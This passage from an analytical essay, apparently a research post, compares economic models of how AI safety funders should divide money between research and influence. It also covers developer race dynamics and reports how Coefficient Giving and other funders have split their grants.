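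The growth rate, r, starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%. The exponent η is 0.3, and λ_C is −0.5, which means only 61% of the immediate work is still useful after a year. The floor for the competition factor is 0.5 instead of 0.02, because only some of this work, such as influencing developers, faces competition.

The community should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year for now if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is 2030. Low rates do well partly because the exponent is small, so using 3% of capacity produces 35% as much immediate work as using all of it.

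In every case, the heaviest crunching began after the most likely year for AGI. On the model's timeline curve, that year comes long before the median. With a 2040 median, it is around 2027. Waiting past that year makes sense in the model as long as capacity grows faster than the chance of AGI falls.

Grants for research and grants for influence can each go toward either building capacity or crunching. For example, developing a new theory of how AI models deceive their testers adds to capacity, while applying it to an AI model that is about to launch is crunching. Earning a developer's trust adds to capacity, and asking that developer to delay a launch uses some of it up. The model therefore doesn't recommend any particular split between research and influence, but it does give funders a reason to look for lasting projects in both while AGI is still some way off.

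The alternate model also differs from the main model in treating trust as part of capacity, which grows, rather than as part of influence, which fades. A long relationship with a regulator may grow like that, but a friendship with a manager at an AI company can end when the manager leaves. A funder whose influence is mostly of the lasting kind should buy more of it early than the main model recommends.

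### A model with research alone

Michael Dickens, who writes about how philanthropists should invest and give, published a simpler model in 2021. In it, a funder can buy only safety research. She needs an unknown total amount of it by the time AGI arrives, and if she falls short, everyone dies. She decides once a decade how much to spend, and after a good outcome she gets value from whatever money she has left.

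With a median date of 2050, spending under the best plan peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median ten years away, spending is about 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. With a median a century away, it is zero for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Dickens noted that the rate never went above 5%, even with a very short timeline, while Cook and Corlouer's funder spends 25–35% when the median is eight years away.

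The value assigned to leftover money explains at least part of the gap. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value, as Cook and Corlouer do, and the funder spent far more each decade and sometimes everything at once. Cook still favors faster spending, guessing in a later comment that money most likely won't be useful after AGI.

Influence probably explains some of the gap too. In Dickens's model, research never goes out of date and the funder can buy any amount instantly at a constant price, so she loses nothing by waiting until AGI is close. Cook and Corlouer's funder has reason to spread her purchases out, because she faces diminishing returns within each year and the price of influence rises while she waits. A funder who thinks those features are realistic has reason to spend faster than Dickens recommends. His model includes only research, so it can't help her choose how to split her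 money between research and influence.

### Whether faster spending would backfire

In the middle case, the best plan spends about $480 million a year. Cook and Corlouer's estimates imply that the field spent about $90 million in 2022, so following the plan would have meant increasing spending fivefold almost at once.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had advised on the project, thought a gain of up to 35% in the community's lifetime impact sounded large for a change as simple as lowering the bar for grants, but could be small compared with the gain from correcting other mistakes. He also suspected that some part of the model was wrong, because lowering the bar that far seemed to him clearly a terrible idea, but he couldn't tell which part.

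Someone replied that the model assumes returns diminish gradually within a year, and asked Kokotajlo whether he thought the extra money would achieve much less than this implies, achieve nothing, or do active harm. Kokotajlo chose harm, and suggested that effective altruists might get a reputation for being ridiculously profligate. He also wondered whether funders were already supporting every project that looked good overall, in which case more money would have nowhere useful to go.

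Other effective altruists shared the worry about reputation. *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* says outsiders often see the movement's spending as wasteful and self-serving. It adds that generous funding gives people a personal reason to agree with the movement's views, which can distort their judgement. *EA and the current funding situation* lists harmful projects and grants below the funding bar among the ways to fail, but warns that a lack of ambition is much harder to notice than bad spending.

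Kokotajlo's objection seems right about the equations, in which more spending always helps. A simple way to allow for harm is to subtract a cost that rises in proportion to spending:

$$\text{yearly gain in influence} \;\propto\; x_I^{0.2} - k\,x_I$$

If k is 0.005, with spending in millions of dollars, the gain peaks when influence spending is about $100 million a year. Raising that spending to $240 million, half of the $480 million, would lower the yearly gain by about 11%. Nobody knows the real value of k, but even a small one can turn the recommended increase into a loss.

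A bad reputation would probably damage influence more than research. A method for catching deceptive models works just as well if people think its funder is extravagant, but a legislator or developer may stop taking the funder's calls. A funder who wants to expand quickly and shares Kokotajlo's worry about reputation should therefore put more of the increase into research and increase her influence spending slowly. His other worry, that good projects may run out, applies to both. She can address it by raising her budget in steps and checking before each new step whether the latest grants still look worthwhile.

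## What changes when other funders and developers respond

When a funder changes her budget, other funders and AI developers may respond by changing what they do. Philip Trammell's main objection to Cook and Corlouer's model is that it leaves these responses out. If one funder controls the whole AI safety budget, and developers behave the same way whatever she does, finding the best plan is an optimisation problem, and a modeller can add many complications to it. A funder who controls only part of the money has to predict how others will respond, which makes the problem a game. Trammell warned that a game quickly becomes too hard to solve as the modeller adds complications.

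Cook called this a fair point. But he thought describing the community as a single funder was close enough, because everyone in it wants to avoid an existential catastrophe. He was also fairly sure that developers weren't putting more effort into capabilities because of the community's safety work.

### When a larger funder makes up the difference

Funders who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Suppose a large funder has $90 million and wants 60% of the field's total spending to go to research. A small funder has $10 million, thinks more should go to influence, and gives all her money to it. The large funder responds by giving $60 million to research and $30 million to influence. If the small funder had chosen research instead, the large one would have given $50 million to research and $40 million to influence, so the total split would still have been 60:40.

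The small funder's money still does some good. Without it, the large funder would have given $54 million to research and $36 million to influence, so her $10 million adds $6 million to research and $4 million to influence. But she has paid for the large funder's preferred split instead of her own.

The next table shows what happens if the second funder wants only 40% of the total to go to research and controls more of the money. Each funder does the best she can, given what the other gives.

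| First funder's budget (wants 60% research) | Second funder's budget (wants 40% research) | First funder gives | Second funder gives | Total research : influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90m | $10m | $60m research, $30m influence | $10m influence | 60:40 |
| $70m | $30m | $60m research, $10m influence | $30m influence | 60:40 |
| $50m | $50m | $50m research | $50m influence | 50:50 |
| $30m | $70m | $30m research | $10m research, $60m influence | 40:60 |

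The first funder gets exactly the split she wants unless the second has more than $40 million. Cook and Corlouer estimated that Open Philanthropy had supplied about two-thirds of the field's spending. If it wanted a 60:40 split and adjusted its grants this way, other funders could not have changed the overall split, even by giving the remaining third entirely to influence. Cook's approximation may therefore work better than Trammell's objection suggests, but only as a description of what the largest funder wants.

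A more general version of this result applies to public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Warr established it in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it. If some wealth moves from one contributor to another, the recipient gives more, the other gives less by the same amount, and the total doesn't change.

The proof is short. Each contributor has wealth w and chooses her gift after taking the other gifts as given, so the total she wants, G, depends on her wealth plus what everyone else gives. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, write this relation as a function ζ, so that G = ζ(w + others' gifts). Inverting it for each of n contributors and adding up gives:

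$$\sum_i w_i + (n-1)\,G = \sum_i \zeta_i^{-1}(G)$$

Only total wealth appears in this equation, so the distribution of wealth among the contributors can't affect G.

Suppose two donors have $60 million and $40 million, and each wants the total given to equal half of her own wealth plus half of what the other gives. They give $26.7 million and $6.7 million, or $33.3 million in all. If $5 million moves from the richer donor to the poorer, their gifts become $21.7 million and $11.7 million, and the total is still $33.3 million. If instead $20 million moves from the poorer donor to the richer, the poorer donor stops giving. Her gift was only $6.7 million, so she can't cut it by the full $20 million, and the total rises to $40 million.

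Neutrality fails when the transfer changes who contributes, as in this last case, or when the money comes from someone who wasn't contributing, such as a government or a newly rich employee of an AI company. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality depends on donors ignoring how their gifts affect the relative prices of other goods.

Crowding out gives a small donor reason to favour whatever the large funder won't pay for, whether that is research or influence. If the large funder never funds election campaigns, she has no campaign grants to cut when the small donor starts giving to them, though she may still cut other influence grants. The small donor should therefore ask her what she would do with and without the gift. Her answer may be more useful than any estimate of the best overall split.

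Matching grants are another way around the problem. Faias and colleagues cite work showing that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts. A small funder who wants a different split can make a similar offer. Suppose a large funder has $90 million and, as in the ρ = 0 case, always spends 60% on research and 40% on influence. The small funder offers to add about 28 cents for every dollar the large one gives to influence, up to $10 million. The large funder gives $54 million to research and $36 million to influence, the match adds $10 million, and influence ends up with 46% of the total instead of 40%. This works only if the large funder believes the small one would keep her money if the large one gave nothing.

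### Patient and impatient funders

Funders may also disagree about when to spend. Trammell (2020) found that patient funders, who discount the future less than others, often do best to wait. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, adds that in the simplest cases impatient funders spend nothing later. Impatient funders have a first-mover advantage because they can spend everything now and leave later needs to the patient funders, who can't undo the early spending.

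Trammell also found that a small patient funder can lose much of her potential impact by ignoring this difference. As her share of the money approaches zero, the payoff from following her own discount rate, relative to following a less patient one, typically grows without limit, because the funders she might copy are already covering the early years.

How patient funders should divide their money depends on how much of the research and influence bought by early spending is left when they begin. At Cook and Corlouer's rates of depreciation, 74% of the research and only 8% of the influence would be left after ten years. Patient funders would inherit most of the research but have to rebuild the influence, so their spending should favour influence. Rising prices weaken this conclusion, especially for relationships that would have been cheap to start ten years earlier.

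### Developers who spend the safety gain on speed

Developers can offset a funder's research in a way that other funders can't. If researchers make safety easier to achieve, a developer can use some of the benefit to increase performance instead. Trammell's work on risk compensation showed that this can make a catastrophe more likely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) helps show how much of the safety benefit might remain when developers race each other.

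In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety, X_s, and performance, X_p. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance. Performance, p, determines its chance of winning the race:

$$s = A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta} \qquad\qquad p = B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

A and B measure how productive spending is on safety and on performance, respectively. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with computing power. (This α is not the stock feedback in Cook and Corlouer's equations.) The higher θ is, the faster safety gets harder to achieve as performance rises. If a disaster occurs, nobody gets the prize.

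A funder's research grants can be thought of as raising A. If two identical developers have fixed amounts of computing power, α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1, and a disaster would lose them only the prize, then each does best to use a share 2/(1+s) of its computing power on safety. When A is about 4.9, each developer uses 40% on safety and has an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 64%.

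Suppose research doubles A. If the developers kept spending 40% on safety, the chance of avoiding a disaster would rise to 79%. But each would rather use some of the improvement to get ahead, so both cut their safety spending to 28%, and the chance rises only to 74%. Their response removes about a third of the benefit. Neither gains on the other, because both have sped up by the same amount.

The research is still worth having in this case, but the developers' response makes influence more valuable. A rule that kept 40% of computing power on safety would recover the lost five percentage points. The funder would have gained less from that rule before her research succeeded, because developers were already choosing 40%.

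Jensen and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens when computing power becomes more expensive, for example through a tax on chips. Combining their two equations gives:

$$s = \frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}\,X_p^{-\theta\beta}$$

Multiplying both uses of computing power by k multiplies s by k^(α−θβ). If θ is larger than α/β, this exponent is negative, so developers with more computing power are less safe, and making it more expensive raises safety. If θ is smaller, a higher price lowers safety. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition holds when identical developers choose their spending strategically. (Their introduction words it the other way round, but the algebra and the abstract agree with the version here.)

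With α and β at 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all computing power cuts the odds of safety by 16%, so a funder might want to campaign for a chip tax. If θ is 0.5, doubling computing power raises the odds by 19%, and the same campaign would do harm. Nobody knows θ for AGI, and successful research could lower it, perhaps by finding methods that work better on more capable models. A funder who pays for both such research and a chip tax campaign should be prepared to drop the campaign if the research succeeds.

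Their results on subsidies suggest that buying influence through investment can backfire. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the funder wants, because the developer gets so far ahead that it no longer has to skimp on safety. Few philanthropists could afford a subsidy that large, and a small one can make a disaster more likely. Helping a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually improves safety, but helping one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces it. In this model, buying shares in a slightly more careful company is therefore a poor way to improve safety unless the shares also bring real control.

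### When developers race and when they pace

Two 2026 models focus on how fast developers choose to go. In one, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom. If the same resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

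Above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A firm that dropped out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward. Below the critical number, they can also make AGI safer, according to UChicago Harris (2026), because developers have enough for both speed and safety.

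The model is a reason to fund influence rather than research, because most of the remedies it supports are institutional: fewer competitors, binding commitments, or a cautious public project that encourages private firms to be more careful. In the model, if one firm can convince its rivals that it will go slower and spend more on safety, they slow down too. So a funder who helps one developer make a commitment that others can check may also affect companies she has no direct influence over.

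*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that competitors copy each other in this way. Players were much more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had done so in the previous round, but their own previous choice made little difference on average. A laboratory game leaves out nearly everything that makes real developers complicated, but the result supports the assumption that restraint, or the lack of it, can spread.

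How far one developer's slowdown spreads to others is less certain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how long three developers take to get from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. They take 18 months if they race, and 69 months under a common limit on the computing power each puts into capability research, set to maximise their joint payoff. If only one developer adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and risk falls by much less.

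In the same calculations, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety but could still race, the chance would fall to 53.6%. The common limit on capability research would lower it to 4.1%. These results depend heavily on the scenario, in which safety research is very productive and the danger ends once the 18 or 69 months are over. Still, they favour spending on influence, especially influence that applies to every developer at once.

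*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) asks whether profit-seeking firms could slow down without a rule requiring it. The model has two firms, each able to develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed, g, between zero and one. If the more capable firm gets above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. This risk may increase as the firm gets further above the threshold.

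When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing isn't stable, and they can instead pace themselves so that safety can catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is stable, because each firm does what it expects the other to do.

A simple case shows what safety research does here. Suppose the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, and both firms start exactly at it. Pacing pays both of them better than racing if the yearly risk is at least:

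$$(1-g)(a-b)$$

Here a is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and b is the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. If a−b is 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the risk must be at least 10% a year for pacing to be worthwhile. If research speeds safety up to 80% of full speed, 4% is enough, because the firms give up less by waiting. Each firm must also resist getting ahead alone, so pacing may be stable only at a higher risk.

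Faster safety progress therefore makes pacing easier to sustain. Cook and Corlouer's model doesn't include this argument for research. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

They also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is a good reason to fund evaluators with access to developers' internal models. At intermediate risk, influence may be especially cheap for what it achieves, since the funder only has to help each firm believe that the others will pace and find out quickly if they don't, rather than persuade firms to act against their interests.

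### Influence that delays AGI

Cook and Corlouer suggest two ways to relax their assumption that spending can't affect when AGI arrives. One is to let influence lengthen the period between the fire alarm and AGI. The other is to replace the timelines p(t) with p(t, I), so that more influence pushes the whole distribution later. They expect the first change to raise influence's share of spending. But they think a funder could delay AGI so little, particularly if it is near, that neither change would affect their results much.

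The size of the effect is easy to estimate for a given arrival date, T. An extra unit of influence now raises the chance of success, Q, in two ways:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial S}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial I} + \frac{dQ}{dT}\,\frac{dT}{dI}$$

The first term is the gain through preparedness, S. The second is the value of a later arrival multiplied by dT/dI, the delay that a unit of influence causes. This delay may be negative if the influence comes from an investment that helps a developer grow.

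On the medium success curve, with rough estimates of today's stocks, a unit of influence raises the chance of success by about 0.51 percentage points through preparedness, and a unit of research raises it by 0.44. If each year of delay is worth three points, as assumed before, a unit of influence that also delays AGI by a week is worth 0.57 points in total, and one that delays it by a month is worth 0.76.

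For a funder with $100 million to spend this year, a competition factor of 0.6 and AGI about to arrive, the best share for research is 63% if influence causes no delay, 60% if each unit of influence adds a week of delay, and 50% if each adds a month. Cook and Corlouer were right that very small delays hardly matter. But at these prices the funder's influence budget buys two or three units, so a month per unit would total only two or three months, which a successful law or an agreement between developers could achieve.

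Delay helps only if something useful happens in the extra time, so a year of it isn't automatically worth three points. Gan examines this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* by following a single developer through the same 18 months. The developer puts 50% of its computing power into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Halving the capability share delays the end of the 18 months by only 4.1 months, because the pace of capability research depends on the square root of the computing power it uses, and the developer's total computing power doubles every six months.

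Slowing capability progress has two opposing effects on risk. Researchers have more time to build safety knowledge before each new level of capability, but people are also exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning reduces risk more than five times as much as the extra exposure increases it. As a result, moving computing power into safety reduces cumulative risk by 25% more when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers.

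This advantage depends on safety research being productive. If it produces only a tenth as much knowledge as in the baseline, the longer exposure outweighs the extra learning, and taking the computing power from customers reduces risk more. The two sources of computing power are equally good when safety research is about 16% as productive as in the baseline. Influence that slows capabilities and research that uses the time well therefore make each other more valuable. The possibility of delay is a reason to spend more on influence, but a funder who expects to win a delay should also prepare research that can use it.

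### Moving computing power inside a developer

A funder might instead persuade a developer to do more safety work without slowing down. In Gan's scenario, the developer takes the extra computing power from its customers, who lose at most about two months of average service in total. Using more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same change lowers it to 14%. Every capability still arrives on its original date, so a developer can make this change without falling behind a rival. Letting the developer cut capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point for the same loss of service.

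Whether taking computing power for safety from customers or from capability research is the smaller loss depends on how much customers could use after the 18 months, when capability research ends and frees its computing power. Cutting capability research delays that moment. If customers could use all the freed computing power, they would lose a lot from the delay, and taking from their current share is the smaller loss. If they could end up using less than about 64% of the developer's total, cutting capability research is the smaller loss. Gan also notes that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. With so much computing power in research, a cut causes less delay, and cutting capability research is the smaller loss however much customers could use later.

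The change adds less to knowledge than its size suggests. A developer that kept its safety share constant could raise that share from 5% to about 15% at the same cost to customers, but this would speed up learning by only 36%. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. Outside researchers would have the same effect if they added a little over a third as much knowledge as the developer was already producing.

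If the safety work a funder can pay for is small compared with what developers do, even a modest chance of changing how a developer allocates its resources may be worth more than another research grant. Research looks better if outsiders can do work that developers neglect. The case for influence is stronger when the work needs large amounts of computing power, since few philanthropists could buy as much as a developer could reassign.

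### Who should pay

All of these sums are small compared with what society might be willing to spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, compares the value of reducing the risk with the value of whatever people would otherwise consume. If s is the share of income a country spends on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \varepsilon \cdot \delta \cdot V$$

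ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses 0.01 for ε, 1% for δ, and 180 for V, which comes from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. Multiplying these gives 1.8%, so it could be worth spending nearly 2% of GDP each year.

Jones treats that as a cautious estimate. His full model gives 15.8% of GDP at its baseline values, and the average over many random draws is more than 8%. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases, even for people who care only about their own lives. The exceptions are mainly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Jones doesn't divide the money between research and influence.

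On his figures, 1% of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than 70 times the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed their funder had to spend in total. Diminishing returns weaken the argument that a philanthropist should spend everything on persuading governments to pay. Suppose the field spends $100 million a year on research. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, adding $290 billion would multiply that year's output by 11, while adding $10 million would raise it by 3%. Spending the $10 million on lobbying would therefore be better only if it raised the chance of getting the $290 billion by at least about 0.3 percentage points. Comparing only the sums of money would put that threshold at 0.003 points.

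Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should spend much more, but points out that Jones doesn't say which body would do it. National governments are the obvious candidates, but they have a poor record on asteroid defence, which is a similar problem because deflecting an asteroid, like making AI safer, benefits every country, whoever pays. By Chevalier's rough calculation, American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life over ten years, a tenth of the figure Jones's approach would use, even though only 9% of Americans in one survey thought NASA shouldn't do this work. Hardly anyone outside the United States and Europe pays for it.

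Chevalier expects AI to be harder, because developing it brings immediate profits and the public can't easily judge the risk. If rich countries pay for alignment research, others may free-ride on it. If the United States accepts costly limits on its own AI development, other countries may take more risks, which would cancel some of the benefit.

If some countries free-ride on safety research that others fund, the research still exists and developers everywhere can use it. But a country that speeds up AI development in response to another's limits makes those limits less effective. A funder who can reach only one government should therefore lean towards getting it to pay for research. A funder who can help several governments agree on limits they can check has a better reason to spend on influence.

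## How funders have divided their money in practice

Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, divided its grants almost evenly between research and influence in the years that Cook and Corlouer studied. They counted $243.5 million that it gave to reduce risks from AI between August 2015 and 2022, and estimated that about $132 million (54%) went to research and $111 million (46%) to influence. They call the sorting very rough. A single grant could be split between the two categories, so a $1 million grant that they judged to be 70% research would have added $700,000 to the research total and $300,000 to the influence total.

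Other people could easily have reached a different ratio, since moving $10 million between categories changes research's share by four percentage points. For example, if the $30 million OpenAI grant was counted entirely as influence because it came with a board seat, counting it as support for OpenAI's research instead would make the split 67:33.

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that Open Philanthropy had supplied two-thirds of the field's spending and that everyone else had divided their money in the same proportions as it did. The field's split between research and influence would have been 70:30 if the others had spent only on research, and 36:64 if they had spent only on influence.

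### Evaluations and training

Evaluations now receive enough money that how they are classified can change the ratio of research to influence spending. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* estimates that Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks. Counting evaluations as half influence would move about $17 million from research to influence.

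Training raises the same problem. Coefficient gave nearly $40 million in 2025 to MATS, a fellowship that prepares people for careers in AI safety, according to *Stop donating to AI safety research*. MATS says that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and they are a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Kairos, which supports university groups among other projects, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. Under Cook and Corlouer's definitions, MATS mostly adds to research because it produces skilled researchers, while Kairos mostly adds to influence because it builds a community. But some of the students Kairos reaches will presumably apply to MATS, so the two grants partly pay for the same careers.

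Some grantees do both kinds of work under one budget. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised over $30 million in 2025 to expand its research and field-building, as it announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. A funder's grant list can't show how much went to each kind of work unless the funder restricted the money.

### Coefficient Giving since 2022

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

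Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the organization's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If both documents count the same grants, the team's share of the total rose from 27% to 45%. Neither document divides the other $194 million from 2025 between research and influence. If half of it counted as research, the split for that year would be about 72% research and 28% influence.

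Coefficient's largest announced AI grants for 2026 also lean towards research. It gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, and staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Epoch's work probably fits better under influence than research, because it may help a legislator decide whether to act, though it doesn't make AI systems safer or give anyone control over them.

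Policy grants are harder to count. *Stop donating to AI safety research* searched Coefficient's list of 158 grants from 2025 for the word "policy" and found three. A commenter named five more grants of over $1 million each, and the post's author agreed that the search hadn't been very robust. The label "governance" is no better, because it covers research as well as advocacy. Coefficient's call for governance proposals, which Granted AI reproduces, included, for example, legal frameworks for AI liability and analysis of how AI might cause harm.

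### Other funders

The fullest current record is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a platform for public grant proposals. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double-counting where one funder gives through another. Cook and Corlouer's estimates imply that the whole field spent about $90 million in 2022, roughly a twentieth of the total expected for 2026.

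The table combines Manifund's figures with the ones above.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Rough split | Missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 2015–2022 | $243.5m | 54% research, 46% influence | An independent sorting of the same grants |
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168m | 27% technical safety | Breakdown of the rest |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351m | 45% technical safety | Breakdown of the rest |
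| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1bn expected | Largest announced grants mostly research | Totals by type of work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $34m | 86% to AI, not divided further | Research and influence totals |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $63m, main round | Unknown | Research and influence totals |
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | $7m | Probably more influence | Purpose of each grant |
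| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | About $250m expected | Unknown | List of AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2025 | $60m | Unknown | Amounts by fund |
| Macroscopic | 2025 | $30m | Unknown | Amounts by programme |
| UK Alignment Project | Total so far | Over £27m | Research | Amount for each year |
| Individual donors with Anthropic wealth | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly everything |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, though Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, supplied $29 million of its 2026 main round. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified the fund's 2025 grantees from their websites and put 86% of the money under AI. Tallinn's stated priorities lean towards influence, including liability laws, speed limits on AI development and committees that could veto it. He also wants to fund safety specifications and controls built into hardware,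 which need research. The fund's plans are a poor guide to where its money goes, since it expected one of its three tracks to give away $2–4 million in 2026 and that track recommended $31 million.

The Future of Life Institute made eight grants in 2025. It has paused its PhD fellowship, and its only open programme pays people who make videos and other media about AI safety, so its grants seem to be moving towards influence.

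The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By November it hadn't published a list of them. The programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Better defences might limit the damage from a dangerous AI system, but they don't fit easily into either of Cook and Corlouer's stocks.

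Government programmes mostly pay for research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools money from the government, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, two federal science agencies jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on understanding and controlling AI systems. A government can already regulate developers, so it has less reason to buy influence over them. For a philanthropist, these programmes count as outside research.

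Manifund's Trace database tracks $3.5 billion in grants, but it can't yet fill in the missing figures on how funders split their money between research and influence. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels, some of which may be wrong, and that some funders' totals are guesses. Grant lists also omit most of the money that safety-minded donors put into the 2026 elections. Counting that money would raise the share spent on influence.

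### Why funders chose these splits

Coefficient has traditionally tried to follow the equal-value rule, under which the last dollar in each of its funds does about as much good. In its 2025 letter, it said it now needs to pay less attention to such comparisons. Many of its best grants far exceeded its minimum standard but were possible only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped set up the organisation. The equal-value rule divides money among existing projects, so it doesn't account for the value of creating new ones.

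Coefficient says it tripled its technical safety grants because it concluded in early 2025 that more capable AI had made safety experiments easier. The field was now shorter of money and people than of useful research directions. In the model's terms, research had become more productive. Coefficient doesn't claim to have found the best overall split, and prefers to spread its AI grants across work that seems useful in many possible futures.

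Staff time probably affects the split as much as any theory of how to divide the money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Renewing a large research grant takes far less staff time per dollar than finding someone to start a policy group. Coefficient's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists policy work in countries that funders have neglected as its first gap. According to Granted AI, Coefficient closed its call for governance proposals in January 2026 to free staff to fill such gaps, though it expected its governance giving to keep growing.

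One commenter doubted that staff time was the real limit and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that such groups might want other funders' money, might already be in Coefficient's queue, or might be able to use the money well but not well enough. If staff time is the limit, a funder should compare how much good each option does per hour of staff time as well as per dollar. Work on influence may then look worse than it does in the model, unless the funder can hire people who already know the field.

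American law also favours research. Charities whose donors get a tax deduction can do only limited lobbying. Groups that may lobby freely can't offer the deduction, and most private foundations can't give them much. *Stop donating to AI safety research* calculates that a $1 million gift to a charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million only $658,750 after tax. If she splits her after-tax spending 60:40 between research charities and lobbying groups, research receives about 69% of the money. So research may receive more than lobbying even when donors spend no more of their own money on it.

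The post's main argument for moving donations to lobbying is that research groups receive tens of millions of dollars each, while the largest lobbying group for AI safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. That gap was real, but the comparison leaves out policy research and community building, and safety-minded groups raised far more for politics in 2026. A commenter added that advocacy charities, which foundations can legally support, were also short of money. If so, large funders' reluctance may matter more than tax law. According to the post, Coefficient can fund lobbying groups but worries about its reputation when the work is politically charged.

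### Money from AI companies

A donor whose wealth is in an AI company has a financial reason to prefer research. Suppose she owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and is considering a $10 million grant to a campaign for a strict safety law. If the law lowered the value of her shares by 5%, she would lose $50 million, five times as much as the grant. Most technical research wouldn't cost her anything beyond the grant, and some of it might help Anthropic sell its models.

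Coefficient has tried to avoid this conflict. In October 2026 it announced that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that nobody has reason to suspect a financial motive behind Coefficient's policy grants. They also give up any control the shares would have brought, which is a drawback if the funder is trying to build influence. The Astralis Foundation, which funds AI safety in Asia and Europe, goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

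The OpenAI Foundation can't easily separate itself in this way, because its wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. It could still fund useful research, but it seems very unlikely to pay for a campaign to slow OpenAI down, and other funders shouldn't count on that.

Owning a stake in a developer doesn't always lead a donor to avoid regulation. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic and still lists speed limits and veto committees among his priorities. Macroscopic, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also invested early in Anthropic, and governance is its only named AI programme. These investors were worried about AI before they bought shares, so employees whose first large fortune comes from the company may give differently.

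### The $4 billion in the model

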